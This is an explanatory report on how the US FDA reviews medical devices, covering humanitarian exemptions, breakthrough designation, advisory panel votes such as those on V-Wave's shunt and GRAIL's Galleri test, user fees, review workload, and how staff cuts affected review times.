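Companies can find it hard to run a large trial for a rare condition, or to recover its cost. Congress created the humanitarian device exemption (HDE) in 1990 for this reason, according to the FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption*. The FDA's orphan products office must first confirm that the condition is rare enough. The company must then show that the device does not pose an unreasonable risk and that its probable benefit outweighs the risk of harm, but it doesn't have to prove effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide within 75 FDA days. The FDA's *Getting a Humanitarian Use Device to Market* also lists restrictions: the law limits profits, hospitals can use the device only under the oversight of an ethics board, and the label must state that nobody has demonstrated its effectiveness for that use. Follow-up evidence can be slow to arrive. The FDA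 lists required studies for several humanitarian devices, including two replacements for an ankle bone, as "Delayed".

Breakthrough designation gives a company faster and closer consultation with FDA staff about its trial plans, and priority for its applications, but it is not a separate route to market. A device qualifies if it could treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively and meets at least one further criterion, such as using breakthrough technology or having no approved alternative. The FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* reports 1,320 designations granted and 210 designated devices authorized by June 30, 2026. Of the 25 authorizations listed for the first half of 2026, 15 were 510(k) clearances. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) describes it as surprising that a device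 can be both a breakthrough and substantially equivalent to an older one. This may be because some devices qualify under criteria other than new technology. The same analysis found that companies had recalled 17 of the 160 breakthrough devices authorized by mid-2025, one of them in a Class I recall. Without a comparison to similar devices that had ordinary reviews, this count does not show that faster review made the devices less safe.

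### The evidence behind three devices

The law requires the FDA to publish a summary of the evidence for every PMA it approves. The agency has also voluntarily published summaries for De Novo devices since 2010. The three devices below show how much the evidence can differ.

| Device | Route and date | Main evidence | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shockwave C2, a catheter that cracks calcium in heart arteries | PMA, February 2021 | Clinical trial without a control group | 384 patients in the main analysis |
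| IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease | De Novo, April 2018 | Clinical study of diagnostic accuracy | 900 patients at 10 primary care sites |
| Echelon staple line reinforcement, used in surgery | 510(k), January 2026 | Comparison of earlier implant studies of the device and its predicate | No new trial for this comparison |

Shockwave had to show that its catheter worked and that patients did well after treatment. In its trial, Disrupt CAD III, about 92% of patients went 30 days without a heart-related death, a heart attack or another procedure on the treated artery, compared with a target of about 84%. The IDx-DR trial tested whether the software could tell which patients had more than mild eye disease. The software correctly identified about 87% of those who had it and about 90% of those who did not.

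Ethicon, the maker of the staple line reinforcement, wanted to sterilize the product with a higher dose of radiation, so it compared existing implant studies of the new version and the predicate, according to Innolitics' copy of the FDA record, *ECHELON ENDOPATH Staple Line Reinforcement (ECH60R)*.

The De Novo study had more than twice as many patients as the PMA trial, although the PMA device was riskier. Photographing someone's eyes is much easier than treating a heart artery and following the patient for a month. The number of patients is therefore a poor measure of how demanding a review was, and a model that used it to predict recalls would also need the type of study as an input.

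## Advisory panels: which applications reach them and what their advice does

The FDA asks outside experts about only a handful of device applications each year. Most are PMAs for new kinds of device, or for devices whose trials left doubt about whether they work. The experts read the evidence, discuss it in public for a day and vote, and then the FDA makes its own decision. In the years researchers have studied, it approved nearly every device the experts supported and some they voted against.

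### When the FDA sends an application to a panel

After 1976 the FDA had to refer every PMA to a panel, which reported its recommendation and reasons. Congress made referral optional in 1990, according to Gibbs and Gibbs in *PMA Advisory Panels*. The FDA can now send a PMA to a panel on its own initiative. It must do so if the applicant asks, unless the information substantially duplicates what a panel has already reviewed. The same rule covers humanitarian device exemptions.

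Companies do not seem eager to ask for a panel review, and many now argue in their PMA that no panel is needed. That argument is easiest to make for the second or third device of a kind, because the company can point to the panel that reviewed the first.

The FDA's *Procedures for Meetings of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (2017) describes when CDRH may seek a panel's advice on its own initiative:

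- The technology is new and likely to have a significant impact on medical practice.
- The trial leaves significant uncertainty about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, for example because it missed its main goal or turned up unexpected safety problems.
- The data are doubtful, perhaps because many results are missing or the investigators often departed from the trial's protocol.

CDRH also considers the level of public interest and whether panel members have special expertise to offer. The chance of a later recall is not on the list of factors, though the list is not exhaustive.

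Any type of application can go to a panel, including a De Novo request or a 510(k). Panels also advise on questions that involve no application, such as how to classify a type of device or how to respond to failures of insulin pumps already in use. In November 2023 a panel discussed how companies should design studies of blood tests that check for many cancers at once, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary Molecular and Clinical Genetics Panel Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). The first PMA for such a test reached the same panel nearly three years later.

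### The "advisory committee" on every 510(k) record

The FDA's public data on 510(k)s include a field called "advisory committee", which gives the medical specialty, such as Ophthalmic or Cardiovascular, under which the FDA groups each type of device. This grouping is left over from the panels' classification work after 1976, and the field does not show whether a committee reviewed the device. The record for a daily-wear contact lens is therefore marked "Ophthalmic" even if the Ophthalmic Devices Panel never saw the application.

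The field cannot mean that a panel reviewed each application, because the FDA clears thousands of 510(k)s a year, while panels considered only about eight PMAs a year between mid-2010 and 2016. For anyone building a recall-risk model, the field roughly indicates the type of device but is not evidence of extra scrutiny. The field may also help explain why the main triage paper calls the FDA's reviewing units "committees".

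### Who sits on a panel

The Medical Devices Advisory Committee has 18 panels, 17 of which cover medical specialties, from anesthesiology to radiology. Each has six or seven standing voting members who serve fixed terms, according to *US FDA Advisory Panel Members’ Assessment of Premarket Approval Process* (Alam, Shi and colleagues, 2024). The FDA adds temporary voting members to suit the device under review.

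*Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) covers 49 PMA meetings held between January 2011 and June 2016. An average of about 11 people could vote at each meeting. Three quarters of these voters were temporary members, and three quarters were physicians. Most of the non-physicians were biostatisticians, engineers and other scientists, with an occasional ethicist or pharmacist. The chair votes only to break a tie, which happened once.

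When a panel reviews a device, the law requires at least two voting members with relevant clinical expertise and at least one who understands the technology. A consumer representative and an industry representative also take part but cannot vote. BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* reports that in April 2025 FDA Commissioner Marty Makary moved to take industry representatives off the agency's advisory committees. Device panels are a special case because the statute provides for their industry seat, and an FDA notice from August 2026 still includes one for any committee acting as a device panel.

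Most members are "special government employees", whom the FDA pays for the days they serve. Members with a disqualifying financial interest in the matter need a waiver to take part. The industry representative is exempt from these rules but receives a copy of the briefing papers with the applicant's trade secrets removed. Career staff used to handle appointments, but three agency officials told the news site STAT that the White House now has to approve new members (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*).

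The 18th panel, the Medical Devices Dispute Resolution Panel, hears scientific disagreements between companies and the FDA. Congress created it in 1997, and by 2010 it had heard only three cases. *Left to Their Own Devices*, a critique of device review, describes the first, which concerned Intergel, a solution meant to prevent scar tissue after gynecologic surgery. An ordinary panel voted against Intergel in 2000 because of a higher infection rate and questionable benefit, and the FDA agreed. The maker appealed, proposed a narrower use and submitted new animal data, and in 2001 the dispute panel voted in favor.

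CDRH also has advisory committees outside this system. The Digital Health Advisory Committee, which the FDA set up in 2023, advises on technologies such as wearable sensors and software that uses artificial intelligence. At its first two meetings, in November 2024 and November 2025, the committee discussed generative AI in medical devices in general and did not review any company's application.

### Preparing for a meeting, and the 320-day clock

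Before a panel meets, CDRH assembles a "Panel Pack" with its summary of the evidence, the questions it wants the panel to discuss and vote on, and material from the applicant. The applicant must submit its material at least 22 business days before the meeting, or 42 if it wants to keep some of the contents confidential. CDRH adds nothing to the pack after the 22-day cutoff, and it may postpone the meeting if major new data arrive shortly before that cutoff. It posts the public version at least two full business days before the meeting.

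The packs can be long. For the V-Wave heart implant, which a panel considered in December 2025, the FDA's summary was 78 pages (FDA, 2025) and the company's was 168 (V-Wave, 2025). According to FDA Law Blog (2018), financial analysts read the FDA's papers closely because the papers are often the first public sign of what the reviewers think.

Panel members also rely mainly on the FDA's account. Alam and colleagues surveyed members in early 2017 and received 64 usable replies. Of those who answered the question, 79% said that written information from the FDA was very or extremely important, compared with 22% for written information from the company. The FDA's choice of what to emphasize can therefore affect the vote, although the company has equal time to present its case.

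Panel review takes time, so the user-fee goal for a PMA that goes to a panel is 320 FDA days instead of 180. GRAIL, which makes the Galleri blood test, submitted its PMA on January 29, 2026, according to Targeted Oncology's *FDA Advisory Committee to Review Galleri MCED Test's PMA Application* (2026). The panel met 237 calendar days later, on September 23. If the application was never put on hold, the 180-day goal would already have passed by then, and the 320 days would run out on December 15. In August, GRAIL expected approval in the first part of 2027, according to MedTech Dive, so it may have been allowing for time on hold.

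### A heart implant before a panel

V-Wave's Ventura shunt is a permanent implant that lets blood pass between the two upper chambers of the heart. Its owner, Johnson & Johnson, is seeking approval to sell it for certain patients whose heart failure persists despite medication. The shunt met two of the FDA's criteria for consulting an advisory panel because it was the first device of its kind and its trial had missed its main goal.

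The FDA announced the meeting on November 4, 2025, in its notice *Circulatory System Devices Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (2025). That was 29 days ahead, more than the 15 the rules require but less than the six weeks CDRH aims for. The FDA's *Agenda* (2025) sets out the day:

| Start | Part of the meeting | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Introductions and conflict-of-interest statement | 30 |
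| 9:30 | Company's presentation, then questions | 105 |
| 11:30 | FDA's presentation, then questions | 105 |
| 2:00 | Open public hearing | 60 |
| 3:00 | Panel's own discussion | 60 |
| 4:15 | Panel discusses the FDA's questions | 75 |
| 5:30 | Vote | 15 |
| 5:45 | Summary of recommendations | 15 |

Anyone can ask to speak at the public hearing. Abrams, a researcher at the consumer group Public Citizen, testified at this one and pointed out that the FDA's own briefing paper was largely critical. Such testimony probably changes few votes. At 39 of the 49 meetings that Maisel-Campbell and colleagues studied, no voting member spoke during the time set aside for questioning public speakers, and only 17% of the members in Alam and colleagues' survey called public comments very or extremely influential. Some members complained that the company had carefully placed the speakers.

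The panel spent much of its time on one statistical problem. The trial had found no benefit for patients as a whole, so the company asked for approval only for a subgroup, patients whose left ventricle pumped out no more than 40% of its blood with each beat. These patients seemed to do better with the shunt, while the others seemed to do worse.

However, it had done the analyses behind this request after seeing the data. The first group was small, and a few patients with many medical events strongly influenced the result. A standard test suggested that the shunt's effect differed between the two groups, but this could be true without the shunt helping one group and harming the other. The panel's statisticians thought the Gail-Simon test might be better for assessing whether it did both. That test gave a p-value of 0.12, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

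For a PMA, members vote on whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe, whether there is reasonable assurance that it is effective, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary Circulatory Systems Devices Panel Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) records the result:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Safe? | 9 | 6 |
| Effective? | 0 | 15 |
| Benefits outweigh risks? | 0 | 15 |

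Most members thought that experienced doctors could implant the shunt safely, though several worried about blood clots and other long-term effects. The panel saw no convincing benefit, so it considered even a modest risk too high. It also doubted that a study after approval could establish whether the shunt worked. That would require a new randomized trial, which would be hard to run and ethically awkward once doctors could prescribe the device.

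Johnson & Johnson said afterwards that it was reviewing the panel's recommendation for more clinical evidence and would keep working with the FDA, according to MedTech Dive. Gibbs and Gibbs note that the FDA announces PMA approvals but not decisions against approval, so outsiders may never see a formal refusal.

On May 23, 2024, an advisory panel considered Guardant Health's Shield, a blood test for colorectal cancer, according to the FDA's *Brief Summary of the Molecular and Clinical Genetics Panel* (2024). The panel voted in favor, and the FDA approved the test that July.

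### A divided vote

The same panel was less sure about Galleri, a blood test for signs of more than 50 cancers. All ten members agreed that the test was safe, but they voted 6–4 that it was effective and 7–2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. These results come from Disabled World's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026), a repost of the company's announcement.

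GRAIL and the FDA's reviewers described the same data very differently. In GRAIL's main study, of 140,000 older adults, the test detected about a third of the cancers that doctors diagnosed over one year. About two thirds of the people with a positive result had cancer. GRAIL's representatives emphasized that many of these cancers have no screening test. The FDA's chief reviewer pointed out that the test had missed two cancers in three and so falsely reassured many patients. ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026) quotes one panel member, the surgeon Victor van Berkel, on voting in favor: "Perhaps my yes is a hopeful rather than an accurate one".

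Members also objected to the description of the test. GRAIL had proposed it for "screening for the early detection" of cancer, but the panel said the company had not shown it to be effective for early detection. The panel wanted doctors to tell patients that a negative result does not rule out cancer and that they still need their usual screening. The FDA can use this advice, which the vote count does not include, when it decides what the label should say.

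The rules encourage comments of this kind. Members vote on the use exactly as the FDA's summary states it, then explain their votes. Those who voted no also say whether a narrower use or other restrictions would change their vote. The voting questions differ for other types of application. A panel considering a 510(k) could vote on whether the device is substantially equivalent to its predicate, and one considering a humanitarian device would vote on its probable benefit.

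Device panels have not voted on approval since 2010, when the FDA replaced that single question with the current three, although GRAIL (2026) announced that the committee had voted "in favor of approval". According to BioWorld (2023), Jeff Shuren, then CDRH's director, said in October 2023 that the center was moving away from votes on whether to approve a product. All three PMA panels described here met after that and voted.

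### How often the FDA follows a device panel

Gibbs and Gibbs examined the 89 PMAs that went to panels from 2005 to 2016, excluding humanitarian devices. Until mid-2010, panel members voted publicly, one after another, for or against approval. The FDA approved 26 of the 37 devices considered under that system. From mid-2010, members voted simultaneously on the three questions, and the FDA approved 48 of 52 devices.

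The new voting system may not have caused the increase. Gibbs and Gibbs suggest that the FDA now rarely sends a PMA to a panel unless the application is fairly strong. Companies also spend months rehearsing for panel meetings, and some weak applications may never reach one.

Of the four devices that the FDA had not approved, three had lost the vote on benefits and risks. The fourth had won all three votes unanimously, but its maker went out of business. These data therefore contain no clear case of the FDA refusing a device that a panel had supported.

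The FDA followed unfavorable votes less often. A majority voted no on about 20% of the questions put to panels under the new system, and the FDA still approved most devices with at least one such result. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues found that panels did not favor approval at six of 49 meetings. Only two of the four unapproved devices went to panels during the period they studied, so the FDA seems to have eventually approved at least four of the six. Some of those approvals may have come only after the company collected more data or accepted a narrower use, in which case the agency may have been acting on the panel's criticism.

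Under the new system, the FDA took an average of 243 days after the panel meeting to reach a decision. More yes votes tended to mean a shorter wait, but the relationship was weak. The vote on effectiveness, the best predictor of the wait, accounted for only about a sixth of the variation.

Studies of drugs show a similar pattern, although drug committees work under different rules. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) examined 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA followed positive votes more often than negative ones and sought advice less often over time, according to the summary in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. The consultancy 3D Communications combined drugs, biologics and devices for 2017 to 2022 and found 86% agreement between the FDA and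 its committees, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions An Increasingly Rare Event*. That figure is more recent than the device studies, but it does not give a separate rate for device panels.

None of these studies tested whether panels improve decisions. That would require comparing how devices performed after approval with and without a panel, but the FDA chooses difficult cases for panels, so the two groups would differ from the start. In Alam and colleagues' survey of panel members, 42% said the information they received on long-term use and outcomes was too superficial, and 34% said the same about serious adverse events. Nearly nine in ten wanted the FDA to consult panel members while companies were still designing their trials. For V-Wave's shunt, this earlier consultation might have been more useful than a panel's verdict on a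 finished trial.

### The fall in meetings

The FDA held 29 advisory committee meetings of all kinds in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to Lawrence. Drug meetings fell by 72% in 2025. Early that year the agency canceled a flu vaccine meeting, and in April its parent department dismissed most of the staff who knew how to organize advisory meetings. BioSpace also describes rapid turnover among the FDA's leaders, which made meetings harder to plan.

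The totals do not separate device meetings, but at least three of the 14 in 2025 seem to have been about devices. The Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November, the V-Wave panel met on December 3, and the FDA's *General Hospital and Personal Use Devices Panel* notice moved another meeting to December 10. Device meetings therefore did not stop entirely during the nine months from July 2025 to April 2026, when no committee met on a drug application. In 2026, the FDA's cancer advisers considered two drugs on April 30, another committee had voted against Capricor's muscular dystrophy drug by July, and the Galleri panel met in September. The FDA has resumed asking for advice on individual products, but these meetings do not show that it has returned to its 2024 pace.

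For comparison, Maisel-Campbell and colleagues counted 49 PMA meetings, or about nine a year. Device panels were therefore already rare before the recent fall, and Gibbs and Gibbs described them as becoming less common.

Officials who want fewer advisory panel meetings say the meetings are slow and expensive. George Tidmarsh, who led the FDA's drug center until late 2025, called meetings on individual drugs "redundant" and wanted to save the effort for broader questions, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2025) in Public Citizen's Worst Pills, Best Pills News. A senior FDA official who spoke to reporters anonymously in March 2026 said panelists "do not do their homework" and may have conflicts of interest.

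The complaint about time is partly justified for devices, since a panel adds 140 FDA days to the goal for a decision. The complaint about cost is weaker, at least for the government. Committees that review medical products cost $10.6 million in fiscal 2024, or roughly $280,000 for each of that year's 38 meetings, according to the Federation of American Scientists report *Policy Entrepreneurship for Regulation, Delivery, and Evaluation of Medical Products*. Companies can spend far more. Sydnexis, whose nearsightedness drug the FDA rejected without holding a meeting, told STAT that it had spent millions preparing for one.

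Critics of the decline in meetings mostly object that it reduces transparency. Without a meeting, the public sees little of the disagreement between a company and the FDA's reviewers until the decision, if at all. The FDA has started publishing letters that explain why it rejected drugs, but Public Citizen says they give only the agency's view, and only after it has decided. Richard Pazdur, who briefly succeeded Tidmarsh, told STAT that public meetings matter more when there is a risk of political influence. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research was more doubtful, and asked what the point of a meeting would be if officials had already decided.

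In interviews with the Federation of American Scientists, members of committees across the FDA said that they lacked training and time to deliberate, and that the agency did not explain its decisions when it went against their vote. For devices, however, the law requires the agency to give its reasons in writing.

Makary has meanwhile convened what the FDA calls expert panels, on subjects such as menopause hormone therapy, antidepressants in pregnancy and food allergies. They are separate from the device panels and work differently. Speakers give short individual presentations, and the FDA does not screen them for conflicts of interest or ask them to answer questions as a group. *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) reports the legal case against them under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which requires public notice, open meetings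 and published documents when an agency seeks advice from an outside group.

The legal dispute is over whether the panels advise the FDA as groups or as individuals. A federal appeals court held in 1993 that the act applies when an agency seeks advice from people collectively, not merely as a collection of individuals. The FDA's website says that "individual experts" on its panels may offer recommendations. Two Harvard researchers, Joseph Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, call this wording an attempt to exploit a loophole and think a court might reject it. Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, agrees that the panels are probably unlawful but doubts that anyone has enough to gain from suing. Even a successful suit might only force the FDA to follow the proper procedures, leaving it free to use the panels to justify decisions it has already made.

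Daval and Kesselheim also argue that the law on new drugs requires committees to meet regularly, so the FDA cannot stop convening them. Devices have a more direct safeguard, because a company with a pending PMA can demand a panel review unless an earlier panel has already reviewed much the same information.

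## Applications, staff and deadlines: the workload of device review

FDA reviewers decide nearly every device application on time, and continued to after the government cut the agency's staff in 2025. The average 510(k) still takes longer than the target the FDA and the industry agreed on, because that target also counts the time companies spend answering questions.

### What arrives each year

Companies sent the FDA more than 21,000 device submissions in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, a fact sheet on the next fee agreement. About 9,450 were types with review deadlines. The fact sheet does not break down the rest, which probably includes applications to run clinical trials and notices of manufacturing changes.

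The FDA's annual counts show which parts of the workload are growing:

| Fiscal year received | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-submissions | 3,383 | 3,172 | 3,180 | 3,911 | 4,202 | 4,502 |
| 510(k)s | 3,830 | 4,084 | 3,858 | 3,976 | 3,657 | 4,151 |
| De Novo requests | 69 | 63 | 80 | 97 | 78 | 69 |
| PMAs and panel-track supplements | 80 | 79 | 47 | 76 | 69 | 90 |
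| 180-day PMA supplements | 184 | 196 | 151 | 171 | 195 | 215 |
| Real-time PMA supplements | 358 | 288 | 276 | 243 | 278 | 276 |

The last three rows add up to 581 for fiscal 2025. The 510(k) total is higher than the 3,867 that CDRH accepted for review that year because it also includes applications that never passed the completeness check and those handled by accredited outside organizations or the FDA's biologics center.

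The number of 510(k)s goes up and down without much of a trend. Pre-submissions, in which companies ask for advice before applying, have grown by a third since 2020 and now outnumber 510(k)s. They may save work later if the advice leads to better applications, but FDA staff have to answer each one, usually within 70 days.

CDRH received 2,781 510(k) submissions in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to the FDA's quarterly data. At that pace, it would receive about 3,700 for the year, down from 3,966 in fiscal 2025. These counts exclude third-party reviews.

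### How many hours a review takes

A PMA takes about 20 times as much staff time as a 510(k), so counts alone give a poor picture of the workload. Each year the FDA publishes the average number of staff hours for each type of application. Multiplying those averages by the number received gives a rough idea of where the time goes:

| Type | Received, fiscal 2025 | Average hours | Approximate total hours | Share |
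|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 4,151 | 104 | 432,000 | 61% |
| PMA or panel-track supplement | 90 | 2,077 | 187,000 | 26% |
| De Novo request | 69 | 717 | 49,000 | 7% |
| 180-day supplement | 215 | 174 | 37,000 | 5% |
| Real-time supplement | 276 | 28 | 8,000 | 1% |

The totals are approximate because the FDA calculates its averages from the applications it finishes reviewing in a year, which are not quite the same ones it receives that year.

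The 104 hours for a 510(k) are about two and a half weeks of one person's work, although several people usually share it. The FDA says one to six or more specialists may take part in a review, depending on the device. The average for a De Novo request rose from 592 hours to 717 in one year. The FDA attributes changes like this to the number and complexity of applications.

The FDA counts 2,088 paid hours, including leave, as one staff-year. On that basis, all the 510(k) reviews of fiscal 2025 took roughly 200 staff-years. The whole device review program used 2,048 staff-years, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*. The rest went to other applications and to work such as pre-submissions, guidance, factory inspections, training and management. If triage cut the time spent on 510(k)s by a fifth, it would free about 40 staff-years, or 2% of the program's total. Reviewers could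 usefully spend those hours on risky devices, but the effect on the agency's finances would be small.

The FDA does not publish the hours its staff spend on individual applications or types of device, so outsiders cannot tell whether a surgical robot takes ten times as long to review as a daily-wear contact lens, or whether devices that companies later recalled had received less review time. The table of averages also omits pre-submissions, the part of the workload that has grown most. The agency must have more detailed records than it releases, since all 1,782 CDRH employees have to report their time.

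### How fees pay for review

Device review cost $683 million in fiscal 2025, according to the FDA. Company fees covered 60% of that, up from 48% in fiscal 2021, and taxpayers covered the rest.

About two thirds of the fee money comes from annual registration fees on about 30,000 factories and other establishments. Most of the rest comes from application fees. The law sets a base registration fee for each year, which is $7,575 for fiscal 2026 before adjustments (Federal Register, 2025). All the fees go into one pool, so an applicant does not pay for its own reviewer, and the FDA keeps the fee for a completed review whether it clears or refuses the device.

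Congress has tried to stop fees from replacing public money. The FDA can collect fees only if the annual appropriation for devices stays close to an inflation-adjusted minimum. In fiscal 2025 that minimum was $439 million, and Congress provided $447 million. The FDA must also spend a minimum amount of public money on device review itself. If the appropriation falls too low, the agency loses the fees and is no longer legally expected to meet that year's performance goals.

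The FDA can spend the fees on studying safety problems in marketed devices, but generally not on enforcement or on inspections unrelated to an application. Companies therefore help pay for the work of meeting review deadlines, while much of the FDA's work on faulty products depends on funding from Congress.

### Which goals the FDA met

In return for the fees, the FDA commits to 25 review goals a year under the current agreement, known as MDUFA V, which covers fiscal 2023 to 2027. Most require the agency to finish a certain share of reviews within a set number of days. Two are shared with industry and measure average total time to decision, including the company's time. The FDA's results for applications received in fiscal 2024, as of September 30, 2025, include:

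| Goal | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First substantive response to a 510(k) within 60 days | 95% | 96% |
| 510(k) decision within 90 FDA days | 95% | 99% |
| De Novo decision within 150 FDA days | 70% | 99% |
| PMA decision within 180 FDA days, without a panel | 90% | 98% so far |
| Written answer to a pre-submission, usually within 70 days | 80% | 99% |
| Average total time for a 510(k) | 124 days | 139 days |

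In its fact sheet, the FDA says that it met or was on track to meet 46 of 48 goals for fiscal 2023 to 2025. The annual report shows that, of those 48, it had met 30 and 16 were still undecided in September 2025. The other 27 goals for those years had too few applications to judge, or none. The FDA missed the 510(k) goal in the table and a PMA goal, both for total time. PMAs averaged 302 days against a target of 290 for fiscal 2023. The FDA partly blames the pandemic for the PMA result, because that goal uses a three-year average and companies had extra time to answer questions until July 2022.

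The FDA now looks likely to miss one of the 16 undecided goals. For 510(k)s received in fiscal 2025, the target for average total time fell to 112 days. As of June 30, 2026, the average in the FDA's data was 141 days, with 98 slow cases still undecided. The official measure leaves out the fastest and slowest 2% of cases, which will lower the average somewhat, but probably by much less than the 29 days needed to meet the target.

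The FDA could hardly have met this target alone. It accounted for 76 of the 141 days. If its share had stayed the same, companies would have had to cut theirs from 66 days to about 36. That would probably have required reviewers to ask fewer questions or companies to submit applications that raised fewer questions.

### Staff cuts and rehiring

In 2025 the Trump administration abruptly eliminated thousands of FDA jobs and gave few reasons, according to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *Device firms back latest MDUFA deal, while patients want more postmarket safety*, a repost of a news story. Many of those jobs had nothing to do with devices. For device review, the FDA's official figures show only a small drop:

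| Fiscal year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDRH staff-years on device review | 1,365 | 1,476 | 1,575 | 1,730 | 1,719 |

In the part of CDRH that contains the eight review offices, staff-years fell by 1.7%, from 1,197 to 1,176. But staff-years funded by public money fell by 29%, and fees covered most of the difference.

These figures probably understate the loss. Fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, before the new administration took office, so people who left partway through the year still count for the months they were paid. Staff-years also don't measure experience, so replacing a veteran statistician with a new graduate leaves the total unchanged.

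Hiring also slowed. The FDA made 79 hires in fiscal 2025, short of the MDUFA V target of 83, and blamed the federal hiring freeze that began on January 20, 2025. Employees who move from other jobs within the FDA can count as hires, so the 79 hires were not necessarily 79 additional people.

CDRH was still trying to restaff in 2026. Mark Leahey, who heads the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, said his group had hoped CDRH would have more premarket reviewers by then. The official count of staff-years for fiscal 2026, the first full year after the cuts, is due by late January 2027.

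### Whether reviews slowed down

If the cuts had seriously disrupted reviews, applications received in fiscal 2025 should have taken longer, since the FDA decided most of them in 2025 and 2026. The FDA's data to June 30, 2026 show almost no change in the averages:

| 510(k)s by fiscal year received | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average FDA days | 75.0 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Average company days | 66.4 | 68.9 | 65.7 |
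| Average total days | 141.5 | 143.6 | 141.2 |
| Decisions later than FDA day 90 | 22 | 33 | 46 |
| Share on time | 99.3% | 98.8% | 97.9% |

The number of late decisions has doubled, though from a very low level, and the increase began before the cuts. The 2025 averages will rise a little as staff finish the remaining cases. Early figures for fiscal 2026 look similar, with 97.6% of 510(k)s on time and an average of 53 FDA days to the first substantive response, the same as in the three previous years.

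The office for eye, dental and breathing devices gave 80% of its 510(k) applicants a substantive response within 60 days in fiscal 2023, short of the 95% goal. By fiscal 2025 it had reached 97%.

The official average for 510(k)s rose by 12 days between fiscal 2023 and 2024, from 127 to 139, while the untrimmed average rose by only two days. Leaving out extreme cases explains why the official figures are lower, but not why they rose so much more. The missed goal for 2024 is therefore weak evidence that reviews became slower.

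Analysts at the investment bank BTIG, however, estimated that 510(k)s cleared in the first half of 2026 took an average of 156 days, seven or eight days longer than before, according to MedTech Dive. BTIG grouped applications by decision date, whereas the FDA groups them by the date received. The increase could therefore be an early sign of delays among applications received in late 2025, most of which are too recent to judge in the FDA's data, or it could reflect the FDA deciding some long-pending applications. The FDA's figures are a better guide to whether applicants in a given year waited longer, because they follow the same group of applications to the end.

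BTIG also estimated that the average PMA approved in the first half of 2026 took 599 days, up from 402 the year before. However, the FDA approved only 23 devices this way, and BTIG said a few outliers caused the increase. In the FDA's data to September 2025, the average PMA decision took 168 to 171 FDA days in each of the three previous fiscal years, although the last average covers only 27 decisions.

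### How the FDA sheds or redirects work

AI tools for reviewers are a recent addition to several older ways of saving time. The most complete is to exempt a type of device from premarket review, so that no future product of that type needs one. Exemption also removes the FDA's chance to catch a fault before sale, so it suits devices like elastic bandages, where little can go wrong.

Reclassification saves less per decision, but the saving can still matter. When the FDA moves a type of device from class III to class II, later makers usually need a 510(k) instead of a PMA. At the average rates, this cuts review from more than 2,000 hours to about 100. The saving for a particular type could be very different, and reclassifying it also takes work. A De Novo grant has a similar effect, because later makers can use the 510(k) route.

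The FDA can also let an accredited outside organization do the first review of a 510(k). The FDA's quarterly report on this third-party program includes the average number of holds and the average time to a decision for each organization with at least five completed reviews.

The third-party review program has stayed small. The FDA counts 510(k)s both with and without third-party and biologics center applications, and the two counts differ by only 100 to 200 a year. Third parties therefore seem to handle at most 3% to 5% of 510(k)s. The FDA also checks their reviews and sometimes repeats them. Its draft commitments for 2028 to 2032 still list "eliminating routine re-review" as an objective, almost 30 years after the program began.

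The program may not save money. Doing 100 to 200 more reviews in-house, at 104 hours each, would take the FDA about five to ten staff-years, or roughly $1 million to $2 million in pay. The FDA spent $1.6 million from its fee reserves on the program in fiscal 2025. The pay saved is probably less than estimated here, because third parties tend to get simpler devices and FDA staff still make the final decision. Companies may value the program more than the agency does if it gets them an answer sooner.

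Recognized standards save review time because the reviewer only has to check that the laboratory applied an accepted test method properly. The FDA's Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) also accredits the testing laboratories. A company that uses an accredited laboratory can submit a summary of the test, which should reduce questions about how the laboratory did it. This only works if reviewers trust the summaries, and the FDA plans more training to keep their questions within what a summary is supposed to cover.

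These methods sort applications by type of device, change or test, and none of them uses the record of a particular company or predicate. A recall-risk model, by contrast, could distinguish between two applications for the same type of device.

### What deadlines do for applicants, and to reviews

The case for deadlines is strongest for small companies. About half of 510(k) applicants and four fifths of De Novo applicants qualify as small businesses, according to the FDA. A company with one product and no sales needs to know when to expect an answer so that it can raise enough money to last until then. Patients also benefit when a useful device reaches them sooner. The FDA credits the fee program with making review more predictable and "dramatically reducing" the average time to a decision.

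The worry is that reviewers will prioritize what the agency measures. All 25 review goals are about time, and none is about how devices perform after they go on sale. The FDA could raise an extra $17 million in fees in fiscal 2025 because it answered enough pre-submissions on time in fiscal 2023, but a fall in recalls would not have let it raise more.

Deadlines affect when reviewers act. The goal for a first substantive response to a 510(k) is 60 days, and at least 40% of these responses arrive between days 57 and 60, according to the FDA's data. PMA reviewers behave the same way as their 90-day goal approaches. About two thirds of the first responses to fiscal 2025 510(k)s were formal requests for more information, which stop the review clock.

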